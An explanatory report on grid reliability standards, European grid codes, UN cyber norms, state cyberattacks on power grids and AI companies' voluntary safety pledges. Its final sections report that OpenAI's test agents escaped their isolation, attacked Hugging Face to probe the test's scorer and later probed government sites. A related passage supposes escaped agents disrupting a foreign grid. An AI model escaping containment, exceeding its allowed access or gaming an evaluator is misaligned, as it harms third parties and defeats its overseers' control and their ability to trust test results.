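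New Brunswick's regulator, the Energy and Utilities Board (NBEUB), issues provincial versions of NERC's standards. NBEUB's *Reliability Standards* lists a version of NERC's rule on power system modelling data that takes effect on 1 October 2026. Other provinces have their own procedures and dates, so the same standard can bind companies on one side of a border before it binds those on the other.

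As with the Basel Accord, companies in both countries can face penalties for breaking the standards, although neither government is bound by treaty to the other to keep them. Engineers can also revise a standard without the governments having to renegotiate an agreement. The arrangement works partly because a grid failure usually harms the place where it starts, so each government would want most of these rules anyway.

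A power grid's reliability depends partly on the rules its neighbours follow. Ontario made NERC's standards mandatory in 2002, but a year later a failure in Ohio, where they were still voluntary, blacked out the province.

### Reliability since 2007

North America has not had another blackout on the scale of 2003. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because such events are rare. Suppose they occur at random, on average once every 38 years, which is the interval between the blackouts of 1965 and 2003. The chance of seeing none between June 2007 and December 2026 would be

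$$e^{-19.5/38} \approx 0.60$$

so there would be about a 60% chance of this record even if the mandatory rules had done nothing.

Figures for ordinary outages are also of little help in judging the effect of mandatory standards. Consistent national data on how long customers go without power start only in 2013, six years after the standards became mandatory. Excluding major events, the average is roughly two hours a year, but most of those outages begin on local distribution lines, which NERC's standards generally do not cover. When major events are included, hurricanes and other storms account for much of the variation.

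Companies had also begun to change before the law did. By August 2004 the American and Canadian governments had published a joint report on progress in the first year after the blackout, announced in *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). Sensors and software improved over the same period, and no comparable grid kept the voluntary system, so there is no control for comparison.

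In September 2011, a cascading power failure that began in Arizona cut electricity to about 2.7 million customers in the American Southwest and Mexico. Investigators again found poor planning and operators who could not see enough of their neighbours' systems, although standards on both had become mandatory four years earlier.

After a freeze in February 2011 shut down power plants in Texas, federal investigators recommended that owners protect their plants against cold. The recommendation was voluntary, and many plants failed again in February 2021. Grid operators had to cut up to 20,000 MW of demand to prevent a total collapse, more than 4.5 million people lost power, and more than 200 died in the storm and outages. The first mandatory cold-weather standards took effect in 2023. The episode is fairly good evidence against relying on advice when protection costs plant owners money and other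 people bear most of the harm. It also shows that a system of enforceable standards can leave an important hazard to voluntary action for years.

### Europe's codes and the Iberian blackout

Continental Europe's grid operators had a stronger form of self-regulation than NERC's. Their association, UCTE, had an operating handbook, which a contract among the operators made binding on them from 2005. Governments and regulators were not parties to the contract.

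On the evening of 4 November 2006, a German grid operator switched off a high-voltage line across the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. It had brought the operation forward by several hours and told neighbouring operators late, and it had not properly checked whether the grid could survive another failure. Other lines overloaded and the network split into three areas, according to ERGEG, the European regulators' group. Modern Power Systems reported that more than 15 million households lost power.

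The operators had broken the basic single-failure rule in their own handbook, the same rule that FirstEnergy broke. But UCTE also credited its standards with guiding the response that prevented a Europe-wide blackout. Agence Europe's *Mobilisation of actors to investigate blackout of 4 November* reported that John Mogg, president of the council of European energy regulators, instead called for proper regulatory oversight of an integrated grid.

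A 2009 European Union law created ENTSO-E, an association of grid operators, and a procedure for turning technical rules into network codes. These codes are EU regulations, so they bind companies without separate national laws, and national regulators enforce them. The EU adopted the main regulation on operating the grid only in 2017, 11 years after the 2006 disturbance. Operators outside the EU that share the continental grid accept similar rules by contract.

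Those codes were in force on 28 April 2025, when all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The immediate problem was excessive voltage. Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Generators can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. As voltage rose in Spain, generators disconnected, which removed some of the equipment holding the voltage down and made it rise further. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes this as the first blackout in the continental grid to involve such a cascade.

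In its final report, published in March 2026, a 49-member expert panel blamed a combination of problems rather than a single cause (ENTSO-E, 2026). The grid had been oscillating, control of voltage and reactive power had gaps, practices for regulating voltage varied, and so did the ability to stabilise the system. The findings point more to missing and outdated rules than to a simple breach of the European codes. Spain's procedure for voltage control dated from 2000. Most wind and solar plants could keep a fixed ratio of reactive to useful power, so they did not respond when voltage rose. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, 2026). Spain's regulator approved a new voltage control procedure less than two months after the blackout.

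Some companies may have broken existing rules as well. A Spanish government inquiry in June 2025 found that several conventional plants required to control voltage had absorbed too little reactive power. The power companies blamed the grid operator for scheduling too few such plants. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) does not settle who was legally at fault, because its stated purpose is technical analysis and learning.

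The panel also lacked the data to fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the collapse, because there were too few synchronised sensors, according to Digital Substation. It counts 21 recommendations in the 472-page report, including mandatory tests, at least every three years, of whether plants can restart without power from the grid.

### Data centres as an abruptly changing load

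AI has given grid operators a similar problem in reverse, because large customers can now disconnect as suddenly as power plants do. When grid voltage dips, a data centre's protection system may switch its sensitive servers to a backup supply within seconds. This is sensible for one data centre, but if dozens do it together, the grid suddenly has far more power than it needs, and voltage and frequency rise.

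At 7:56 on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure took a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia out of service. The grid's protection isolated the fault correctly, but nearby data centres cut their demand by 2,970 MW. The voltage then rose as a result, which caused a second group to disconnect. PJM reported that total demand in its region fell from 99,984 MW to 96,205 MW, or 3.8%. Its operators cut generation and restored balance in nine minutes, well within NERC's 30-minute limit, and the event did no serious damage. But similar events in July 2024 and February 2025 had each involved only about 1,500 MW.

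AI training can also make a data centre's demand swing sharply while it stays connected, because thousands of chips may start and pause their calculations together. Scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI have warned that these swings can physically damage the grid, but data centres do not usually have to share information about them, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

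NERC began in September 2025 with a Level 2 alert that recommended better practices for connecting large customers. The replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centres. On 4 May 2026 it issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) lists seven "essential actions", including modelling data centres separately, testing them before connection, recording how they behave during faults and setting up direct communication with their operators. Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert and report their progress by 3 August. Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) says they had to answer 33 questions. The alert did not require them to take any of the seven actions, and it placed no obligations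 on data centres.

On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to submit standards for "computational loads" by the end of the year because it wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". FERC has the legal authority to do this because section 215 covers all "users" of the main power system as well as its owners and operators (Nelson Mullins, 2026). It had not previously used section 215 to regulate a class of electricity customers in this way.

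The companies that would have to follow the standards could vote on them. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, wrote to industry chief executives in August to urge them to pass the drafts on the first ballot. That month NERC also raised the proposed site threshold from 20 MW to 50 MW (Ampyx Cyber, *NERC Computational Load Registration*, 2026). The drafts passed their final ballot by mid-October (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). NERC and PJM then sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

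| Measure | Whom it covers | What is mandatory in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NERC Level 3 alert | Grid companies | Acknowledgement and reporting, but not the seven actions |
| NERC's first data-centre standards | Sites of 50 MW or more, connected at 100 kilovolts or above | Nothing until FERC approves them and they take effect |
| PJM's proposal to keep data centres connected during disturbances | Data centres and other large computing sites in its region | Nothing until FERC approves it |
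| NERC standards on staying connected | Data centres | Nothing yet; PJM expects them in 2027 |

NERC's first standards will not fix the fault that caused the July event, because they cover procedures and do not set the minimum voltage or frequency disturbance that a data centre must withstand. PJM's proposal may close that gap sooner in its own region. A purely voluntary rule is unlikely to do so, because a data centre that stays connected during a disturbance risks its own servers, while most of the benefit goes to other grid users.

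### AI in the control room

Grid operators also use AI to forecast demand and the output of wind and solar plants and to look for signs of failing equipment, and it can suggest how to reroute power. The risk is greater when the software acts by itself, or when operators trust advice they can't check another way. FirstEnergy's operators lost track of their grid in 2003 because conventional alarm software had failed without their knowledge. An AI system could fail less visibly, by continuing to give plausible but wrong advice.

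In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several other countries published principles for using AI in industrial control systems. The agencies advise operators to test AI before relying on it, keep people responsible for safety decisions and be able to fall back on conventional controls. The principles are voluntary, unlike the EU AI Act's planned requirements for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure.

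American grid companies still have binding duties when they use AI. NERC's standards require qualified operators and secure control systems, whatever software a company buys. In March 2026, FERC approved stronger cybersecurity requirements for control systems in NERC's lowest risk category (FERC, 2026). These rules can make a company responsible for an unsafe operating decision or a poorly protected system, but they do not specify how accurate an AI model must be before operators may rely on it.

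## United Nations norms against cyberattacks on critical infrastructure

A regulator can make a power company secure its control systems, but it cannot stop a foreign government from attacking them. No global treaty deals specifically with such attacks in peacetime. Governments rely instead on eleven voluntary norms that experts from 20 states, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on at the United Nations in June 2015.

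### The eleven norms of 2015

The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) lists the norms under the letters (a) to (k). In short, states should:

- (a) cooperate to make the use of information technology more stable and to prevent harmful practices;
- (b) consider all the relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to establish who caused it;
- (c) not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts;
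- (d) cooperate against criminal and terrorist uses;
- (e) respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression;
- (f) not damage or impair critical infrastructure in breach of international law;
- (g) protect their own critical infrastructure;
- (h) respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's infrastructure is under attack;
- (i) protect supply chains and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools;
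- (j) encourage responsible reporting of software vulnerabilities;
- (k) not attack other states' computer emergency response teams, or use their own teams for attacks.

Norm (f) comes closest to a ban on attacking power grids, but it covers a state's activity only if that activity is "contrary to its obligations under international law" and intentionally damages infrastructure or otherwise impairs its service to the public. Pawlak and Géry (2024), in *Why the World Needs a New Cyber Treaty for Critical Infrastructure*, point out that together these two conditions give infrastructure less protection than general international law already does. A government that breaks into a foreign grid's control network and waits there, without damaging anything, can argue that it has complied with the norm.

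A later group of experts from 25 states added guidance in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021). Each state decides which of its own infrastructure is critical. The experts' examples include energy, water, health care and elections, and they added that leaving a sector off the list does not condone attacks on it. States also choose their own protective measures under norm (g), so it would be hard to show that a government with weak rules had broken the norm.

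Under norm (h), a victim can ask any state for help, and can ask the state whose territory an attack is coming from to mitigate it. That state should offer whatever help is reasonably available, but under the guidance it need not guarantee a result. The norm is not much weaker in substance than the 1986 convention on nuclear assistance, which does not oblige a party to help either.

In resolution 70/237, adopted without a vote on 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the experts' report. All UN members later reaffirmed the norms in working groups open to every state, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms*. The norms therefore have formal support from about twice as many states as have joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

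### Blackouts in Ukraine

On the day the Assembly adopted that resolution, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. They had entered the networks of three regional power companies months earlier through emails with infected attachments. They used stolen passwords to take over the operators' controls and disconnect substations. Staff restored power within about six hours, largely by travelling to the substations and working the switches by hand.

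In December 2016, hackers attacked a transmission substation near Kyiv with software that could automatically send switching commands to grid equipment. About a fifth of the city lost power for roughly an hour.

Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days of the first attack. American investigators went to Ukraine to help but did not name a culprit in their public account in February 2016. Formal penalties came more than four years later, in July 2020, when the European Union sanctioned a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, partly for the two grid attacks. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six GRU officers over these and other operations. Russia denies involvement and does not extradite its citizens, so a trial is unlikely.

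### The attack on Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, hackers damaged control equipment where more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms connect to the grid. The grid operator could no longer communicate with the sites or control them remotely, but they kept generating. The hackers also tried to erase data at a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, but security software blocked them. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency response team, compared the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

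In August, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed a further attack. The hackers had shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. Operators reacted quickly enough to keep the heat on.

CERT Polska found that the servers, routers and traffic patterns closely matched those of a group known as Berserk Bear or Static Tundra, which analysts link to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security companies ESET and Dragos instead attributed the attack, with moderate confidence, to Sandworm, the GRU group behind the Ukrainian blackouts.

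On 13 July 2026 the EU and the United Kingdom publicly blamed Centre 16. The UK government said in *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* that 500,000 people could have lost electricity, although CERT Polska had described a threat to heating. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) said Russia's actions violated both international law and the agreed norms, but did not identify a particular legal rule.

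The EU froze the assets of nine people and four entities and imposed travel bans, and Britain sanctioned 24 people and entities. *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts* (Koroleva, 2026) notes that Centre 16 itself was not on the list. Many of the targets were GRU officers, criminals or propagandists, and the announcements did not connect them with the Polish attack. American prosecutors had already charged three Centre 16 officers over years of intrusions into energy companies, in a case made public in March 2022. If the European attribution is right, those charges evidently did not deter the unit from targeting energy systems.

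| Target | Effect | Blamed on | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power companies, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours | Russia's GRU | EU sanctions and US charges in 2020 |
| Kyiv substation, December 2016 | About a fifth of the city without power for an hour | Russia's GRU | The same sanctions and charges |
| Energy companies in many countries, 2012–2017 | Intrusions, no known blackout | Russia's FSB | US charges, made public in 2022 |
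| American infrastructure, warning in February 2024 | Long-term access, no known blackout | China | Joint warning by five countries; US removal of malware from routers |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Damaged equipment and a stopped turbine, heat and power maintained | Russia's FSB | EU and UK statements and sanctions in July 2026 |

In a 2024 warning, Western agencies said that Chinese hackers were preparing for attacks in a possible conflict with the United States. China denies this. Norm (f) is weakest against this kind of preparation, and the United States has its own reasons to leave that gap open. In 2019 the New York Times reported that American forces had placed software inside Russia's power grid.

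The norms did not stop determined attackers in these cases, but the number of attacks they prevented cannot be determined from the cases. Pawlak and Géry judge that the norms and the agreement that international law applies online have had a negligible impact. They cite International Energy Agency figures, which indicate that attacks on infrastructure at least doubled in most sectors between 2020 and 2022. However, criminals carry out many such attacks, so the total is a poor measure of whether governments are keeping their word. Blackouts caused by hackers have remained rare, possibly because states hold back, but also because such blackouts are hard to cause and operators can often restore power by hand.

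The norms have had a clearer effect on how governments respond. In *Cyber / Russia*, a statement from its diplomatic service (EEAS), the EU told Russia to adhere to the UN norms, and a week later it raised the case at the UN. The EU also imposed penalties faster than before, about six and a half months after the attack on Poland. But its power to impose them comes from its own sanctions law, so it did not need the norms to act. Travel bans and frozen European accounts probably have little effect on a serving Russian intelligence officer.

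### Who did it, and in what sense

Attribution can mean three things. Technical attribution connects an attack to a group through its software, servers and habits. Political attribution is a government's decision to publicly blame another government. Legal attribution establishes that the conduct counts as a state's own, either because a state body carried it out or because others acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

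The disagreement over whether the FSB or the GRU carried out the attack in Poland matters much less for legal attribution than for technical attribution. Both are organs of the Russian state, so Russia would be responsible in either case. The agency's identity does matter when a government wants to sanction or charge the right people. Legal attribution is harder when a state uses criminals or private companies, which the EU says Russia increasingly does.

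Governments often keep their best evidence about who carried out a cyberattack secret and do not want to reveal how they got it. The 2021 guidance says only that a victim should consider technical details, scale, context and any consultations with the other state, and should support its assessment with facts. No international body checks this assessment. An accused government can therefore dismiss the accusation as political, and countries without comparable intelligence services must decide whom to trust.

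### Proposals for a binding treaty

A treaty could give a victim state more ways to respond to a cyberattack. When a state breaches a legal duty, the victim may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts such as suspending some of its own obligations towards the offender. If a state has broken only a voluntary norm, others may respond only in ways that were already lawful, such as expelling diplomats.

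Pawlak and Géry, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, propose a treaty built mainly on positive obligations to secure infrastructure, share information and help other countries. The treaty could also ban attacks, but they expect governments to agree more easily on the positive obligations than on a prohibition. States would report on what they had done, a permanent secretariat could support them, and a chapter on technical assistance would direct aid to countries that could not comply alone.

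Critics object that states would never agree on what counts as critical infrastructure. For positive duties, Pawlak and Géry would let each state choose. A government could designate almost everything, but it would have to supervise it all. Under the EU's 2016 cybersecurity directive, most members named fewer than 500 operators of essential services, while Finland named almost 11,000 and took on the cost of overseeing them. A prohibition on attacks would need tighter wording and could define the forbidden effects instead of the protected targets. For instance, an attack on a wind farm's computers would be illegal if it harmed citizens or businesses beyond an agreed level.

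The attack on Poland supports the emphasis on defence. Security software protected the largest plant. At the smaller one, the hackers got in with the help of a misconfiguration that CERT Polska found to be common in Poland and believes to be widespread abroad. An international duty to find and correct such weaknesses would be useful even if nobody identified the attacker. However, it would not deter an attack, and a well-funded intelligence agency may find another way in.

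Attribution is a serious obstacle for a prohibition. A ban increases the legal and reputational consequences of being caught but does not make violators easier to catch. Pawlak and Géry therefore consider it essential to have a procedure for settling disputes, but they concede that the states most often associated with hostile operations may refuse to join a treaty that includes one.

Dual-use tools are also hard to restrict by treaty. A program that searches for weaknesses can serve a power company's own security team or an intruder, and the attackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine did so through the power companies' ordinary control systems. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell from a piece of software how its owner intends to use it. A treaty would therefore have to regulate conduct or effects rather than possession.

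Western governments have mostly argued that existing law is enough and that states should put the agreed norms into practice. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, an earlier expert group concluded that international law applies to states' use of information technology. That law forbids the use of force and coercive intervention in another state's affairs, and the duty to prevent cross-border harm may also apply. But governments disagree about the details. France treats some intrusions as violations of its sovereignty, whereas Britain has argued that sovereignty alone does not create a separate rule against them. The existing-law argument is much stronger for an attack that causes deaths or a long blackout than for one like the Polish case, in which equipment was destroyed but the public hardly noticed.

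Russia, which Western governments blame for most of these attacks, is also the main advocate of a binding treaty. At the UN in July 2026, its delegation again called for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by the Russian information security association NAIIS. Western officials suspect that Moscow wants international backing for controlling what people say online. Pawlak and Géry reject Russia's 2023 draft because it covers information security in general and, in their view, uses international law for political advantage. They still want Western states to propose a narrower treaty, because otherwise those states can only react to Russian drafts.

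### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

Russia did obtain a binding treaty on a related subject, the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Russia had wanted it to also cover "extremism", "subversion" and discrediting the authorities, but the final text deals mainly with offences such as hacking and fraud, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*.

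Each party must criminalize certain acts, including illegal access to computer systems, interference with data or systems, online fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material. It must give its police the power to preserve and collect electronic evidence, and it must cooperate with other parties on extradition and investigations. A party may set heavier sentences for offences that affect critical information infrastructure.

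These duties concern what individuals and companies do, and the convention does not forbid governments from attacking another country's grid. Ukraine could ask Russia for evidence against the hackers who caused a blackout, but a state may refuse a request it believes would harm its sovereignty or security. If a state ordered the attack, it would also be the one best placed to supply the evidence. The convention could be more useful against criminals who extort money from power companies, if the country where they live wants to stop them.

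The convention opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. In April 2026, Vietnam became the third state to ratify it, according to Viet Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*. By October, 95 states had signed, said a Russian prosecutor cited in Sputnik Việt Nam's *95 quốc gia đã ký Công ước LHQ về tội phạm mạng* (2026). Russia planned to submit the convention to its parliament by the end of 2026 and ratify it with reservations.

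Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that states failed in January 2026 to agree on rules for future meetings of the parties to the UN Cybercrime Convention, mainly because they differed over the role of civil society groups. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider negotiating an additional protocol before the convention is in force. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, sees this as another opening for Russia's plans to control information.

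### A permanent forum without enforcement

In July 2025, states agreed by consensus to create a permanent UN body, the Global Mechanism, which has taken over work on the norms. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* recounts that Russia immediately disputed the nomination of the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, at the first organisational session in March 2026. At the first full session, on 20–24 July 2026, states adopted the agendas for 2026 and 2027 but made no progress on whether to create new legal duties.

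The UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision. It works in five-year cycles that end with a review conference. Two thematic groups will hold their first meetings on 7–11 December 2026, one on new threats to critical infrastructure and the other on helping countries to protect it. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* predicts modest results from the first cycle, such as turning a directory of national contacts into a working channel for communication during crises.

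That would give norm (h) some practical value, because a government under attack needs to know whom to call. But reporting on how states apply the norms is voluntary. If its members agreed, the Global Mechanism could, without a treaty, ask for regular reports like those under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Any refusal to report would then at least be visible.

Access for outside experts has been an early point of conflict. EU Cyber Direct reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part. Any single state can block an organisation without giving a reason. Western states complained about the exclusions, but they use this power too. According to the EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026), Estonia, backed by the whole EU, objected to the Russian company Positive Technologies because it was supporting Russian operations.

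### AI-assisted attacks

At the July session, several governments said AI strengthens attackers by automating the search for vulnerabilities and helping the less skilled, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. The EU told the meeting that attackers now use new AI models to exploit previously unknown flaws almost as soon as they are discovered. AI also helps defenders. *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* describes systems that detect malware without human help and tools that rewrite insecure old code, though many industrial control systems are hard to update quickly.

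The norms on assistance are less useful against fast attacks. A government may need hours to find the right official abroad, explain the problem and get a reply, and an automated attack could be over by then. AI may also make attribution harder. CERT Polska's case against Berserk Bear rested partly on the group's known ability to attack industrial equipment, and that kind of evidence will count for less if AI gives criminal gangs and small states the same ability.

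Whether the norms apply also depends heavily on what a state knows and intends. No government ordered OpenAI's agents to break into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. If agents escaped in a similar way and disrupted a foreign grid, norm (f) would not apply, because no state would have conducted or knowingly supported the attack. Norm (h) fits better, since the affected state could ask the agents' home country to help stop them. However, norm (h) refers to "malicious" activity, and its drafters had human attackers in mind.

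Governments have been slow to address AI in UN cybersecurity talks. The United States and Israel opposed detailed treatment of AI in the talks that ended in 2025, arguing that it was outside the group's mandate. At the July 2026 session, some states again wanted to avoid duplicating other UN discussions on AI. The thematic group on new threats could still take up the subject, because its mandate includes technological developments that affect critical infrastructure.

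AI strengthens the case for binding duties to defend infrastructure more than the case for a ban on state attacks. A ban would not apply to criminals using capable AI models, or to AI agents that attack without being told to. Duties to secure control systems and fix known flaws would help against both, and against intelligence services, without anyone first having to prove who was responsible.

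## Safety pledges by AI companies

The UN's cyber norms apply only to governments, so governments have also asked AI companies for promises. The two main sets are the commitments the White House obtained starting in 2023 and those companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Neither set includes a penalty for breaking a promise.

### Eight promises to the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Each company promised to:

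- have its own staff and outsiders test models for dangerous abilities and other risks;
- share information about risks with governments and other companies;
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy of the model;
- reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content;
- report publicly on what its models can and cannot do and on their safety;
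- research risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
- support AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the scope of the promises changed. The July text covered only models more powerful overall than any then available, including GPT-4, so a company behind the leaders could keep releasing new models that the text did not cover. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best model. The text did not specify what evidence would show that a company had kept its promises, and nobody was responsible for checking.

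Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places.

Companies scored lowest on their promise to protect model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. This promise had three indicators, so the other five companies must have earned about 8 of 15 possible points, which means that even they had documented only about half of what they promised.

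These scores measure what companies disclose. Only the promise on public reporting required a company to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe in detail how it protects its model weights. Some signatories largely do not develop models. A high score is also limited evidence of conduct, because it rests on the company's own account. The scores also do not show what the pledge changed. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they did to meet each part of it.

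There is some sign that the commitments influenced OpenAI. In October 2023 the company reported its progress on them and described its work on a Preparedness Framework, according to the entry *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents. OpenAI still uses that framework to decide which risks are too serious for it to keep developing or releasing a model.

### The Seoul commitments

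Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Besides the large American developers, they included Mistral, Samsung, Naver, China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two organisations from the Middle East, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) notes that more had joined by February 2025, and Longterm Wiki puts the total at 20.

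The companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025, explaining how they would measure and manage severe risks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not mitigate its risks, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. The first promise was more precise than anything in the White House text, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document by a certain date. The second was much vaguer, because each company could set its own threshold for intolerable risk. Governments postponed the question of common thresholds to the French summit, which did not settle it.

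There was already reason to doubt that companies would comply. At the previous summit, in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had still not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted 12 companies with published safety frameworks in March 2025, a month after the Seoul deadline. More than a year later, Z.ai still had none, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which also urged Mistral to publish a full one. Neither company faced any formal consequence under the Seoul commitments.

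The index covers more than the Seoul promises. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. These are some of the grades, with a column added for the Seoul signatories:

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B- | B+ | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | B- | D+ | C |
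| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | B- | D | C |
| Meta | Yes | C- | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | Yes | D- | D | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- | D | F | D- |
| xAI | Yes | D | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | D- | F | F |

Below the top four, companies that signed the Seoul commitments did not clearly earn better grades than those that did not. Z.ai, which signed, has almost the same score as Alibaba, which did not, and Mistral, which signed, ranks below DeepSeek, which did not. However, nine companies are too few to prove much.

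The index reflects companies' conduct more closely than the White House study does, because the experts also considered news reports, test results and answers to a company survey. For example, xAI has published a framework, but the experts found no procedure linking a breach of its thresholds to a decision about release. Still, most of the evidence is public, and companies choose whether to answer the survey. The grades also depend on the experts' standards. The Future of Life Institute campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, so it is not neutral on how cautious companies should be.

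### Which promises the companies loosened

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The institute urges Anthropic to reverse the change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

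AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma because a company that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers to rivals that carry on. But a pledge to pause only if rivals do too has little effect while those rivals continue.

Other parts of the frameworks became stricter. Google DeepMind extended its framework to cover manipulation, misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) and models used inside the company. Anthropic committed to outside audits. Several companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, although the index found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits.

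California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. This turns much of the first Seoul promise into law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of California's law and the EU's code of practice. Its Preparedness Framework remains a separate company policy and in places goes beyond the law. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the Preparedness Framework can define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power.

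Keeping two documents benefits the company. If a law punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks, they have a reason to write frameworks that are easy to keep and to put their more ambitious promises elsewhere. It is unknown whether OpenAI had this in mind. Because developers have this incentive, a legislature that wants firm limits will have to write some of them itself.

### The break-in of July 2026

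In July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking abilities with tens of thousands of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

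At the end of July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause training. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). The pause covered its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI also acknowledged that its safety rules were out of date and began rewriting them (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

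OpenAI paused training of its latest models again from 20 September to 1 October. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes the incident that led to the pause. In the same month, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as people intend.

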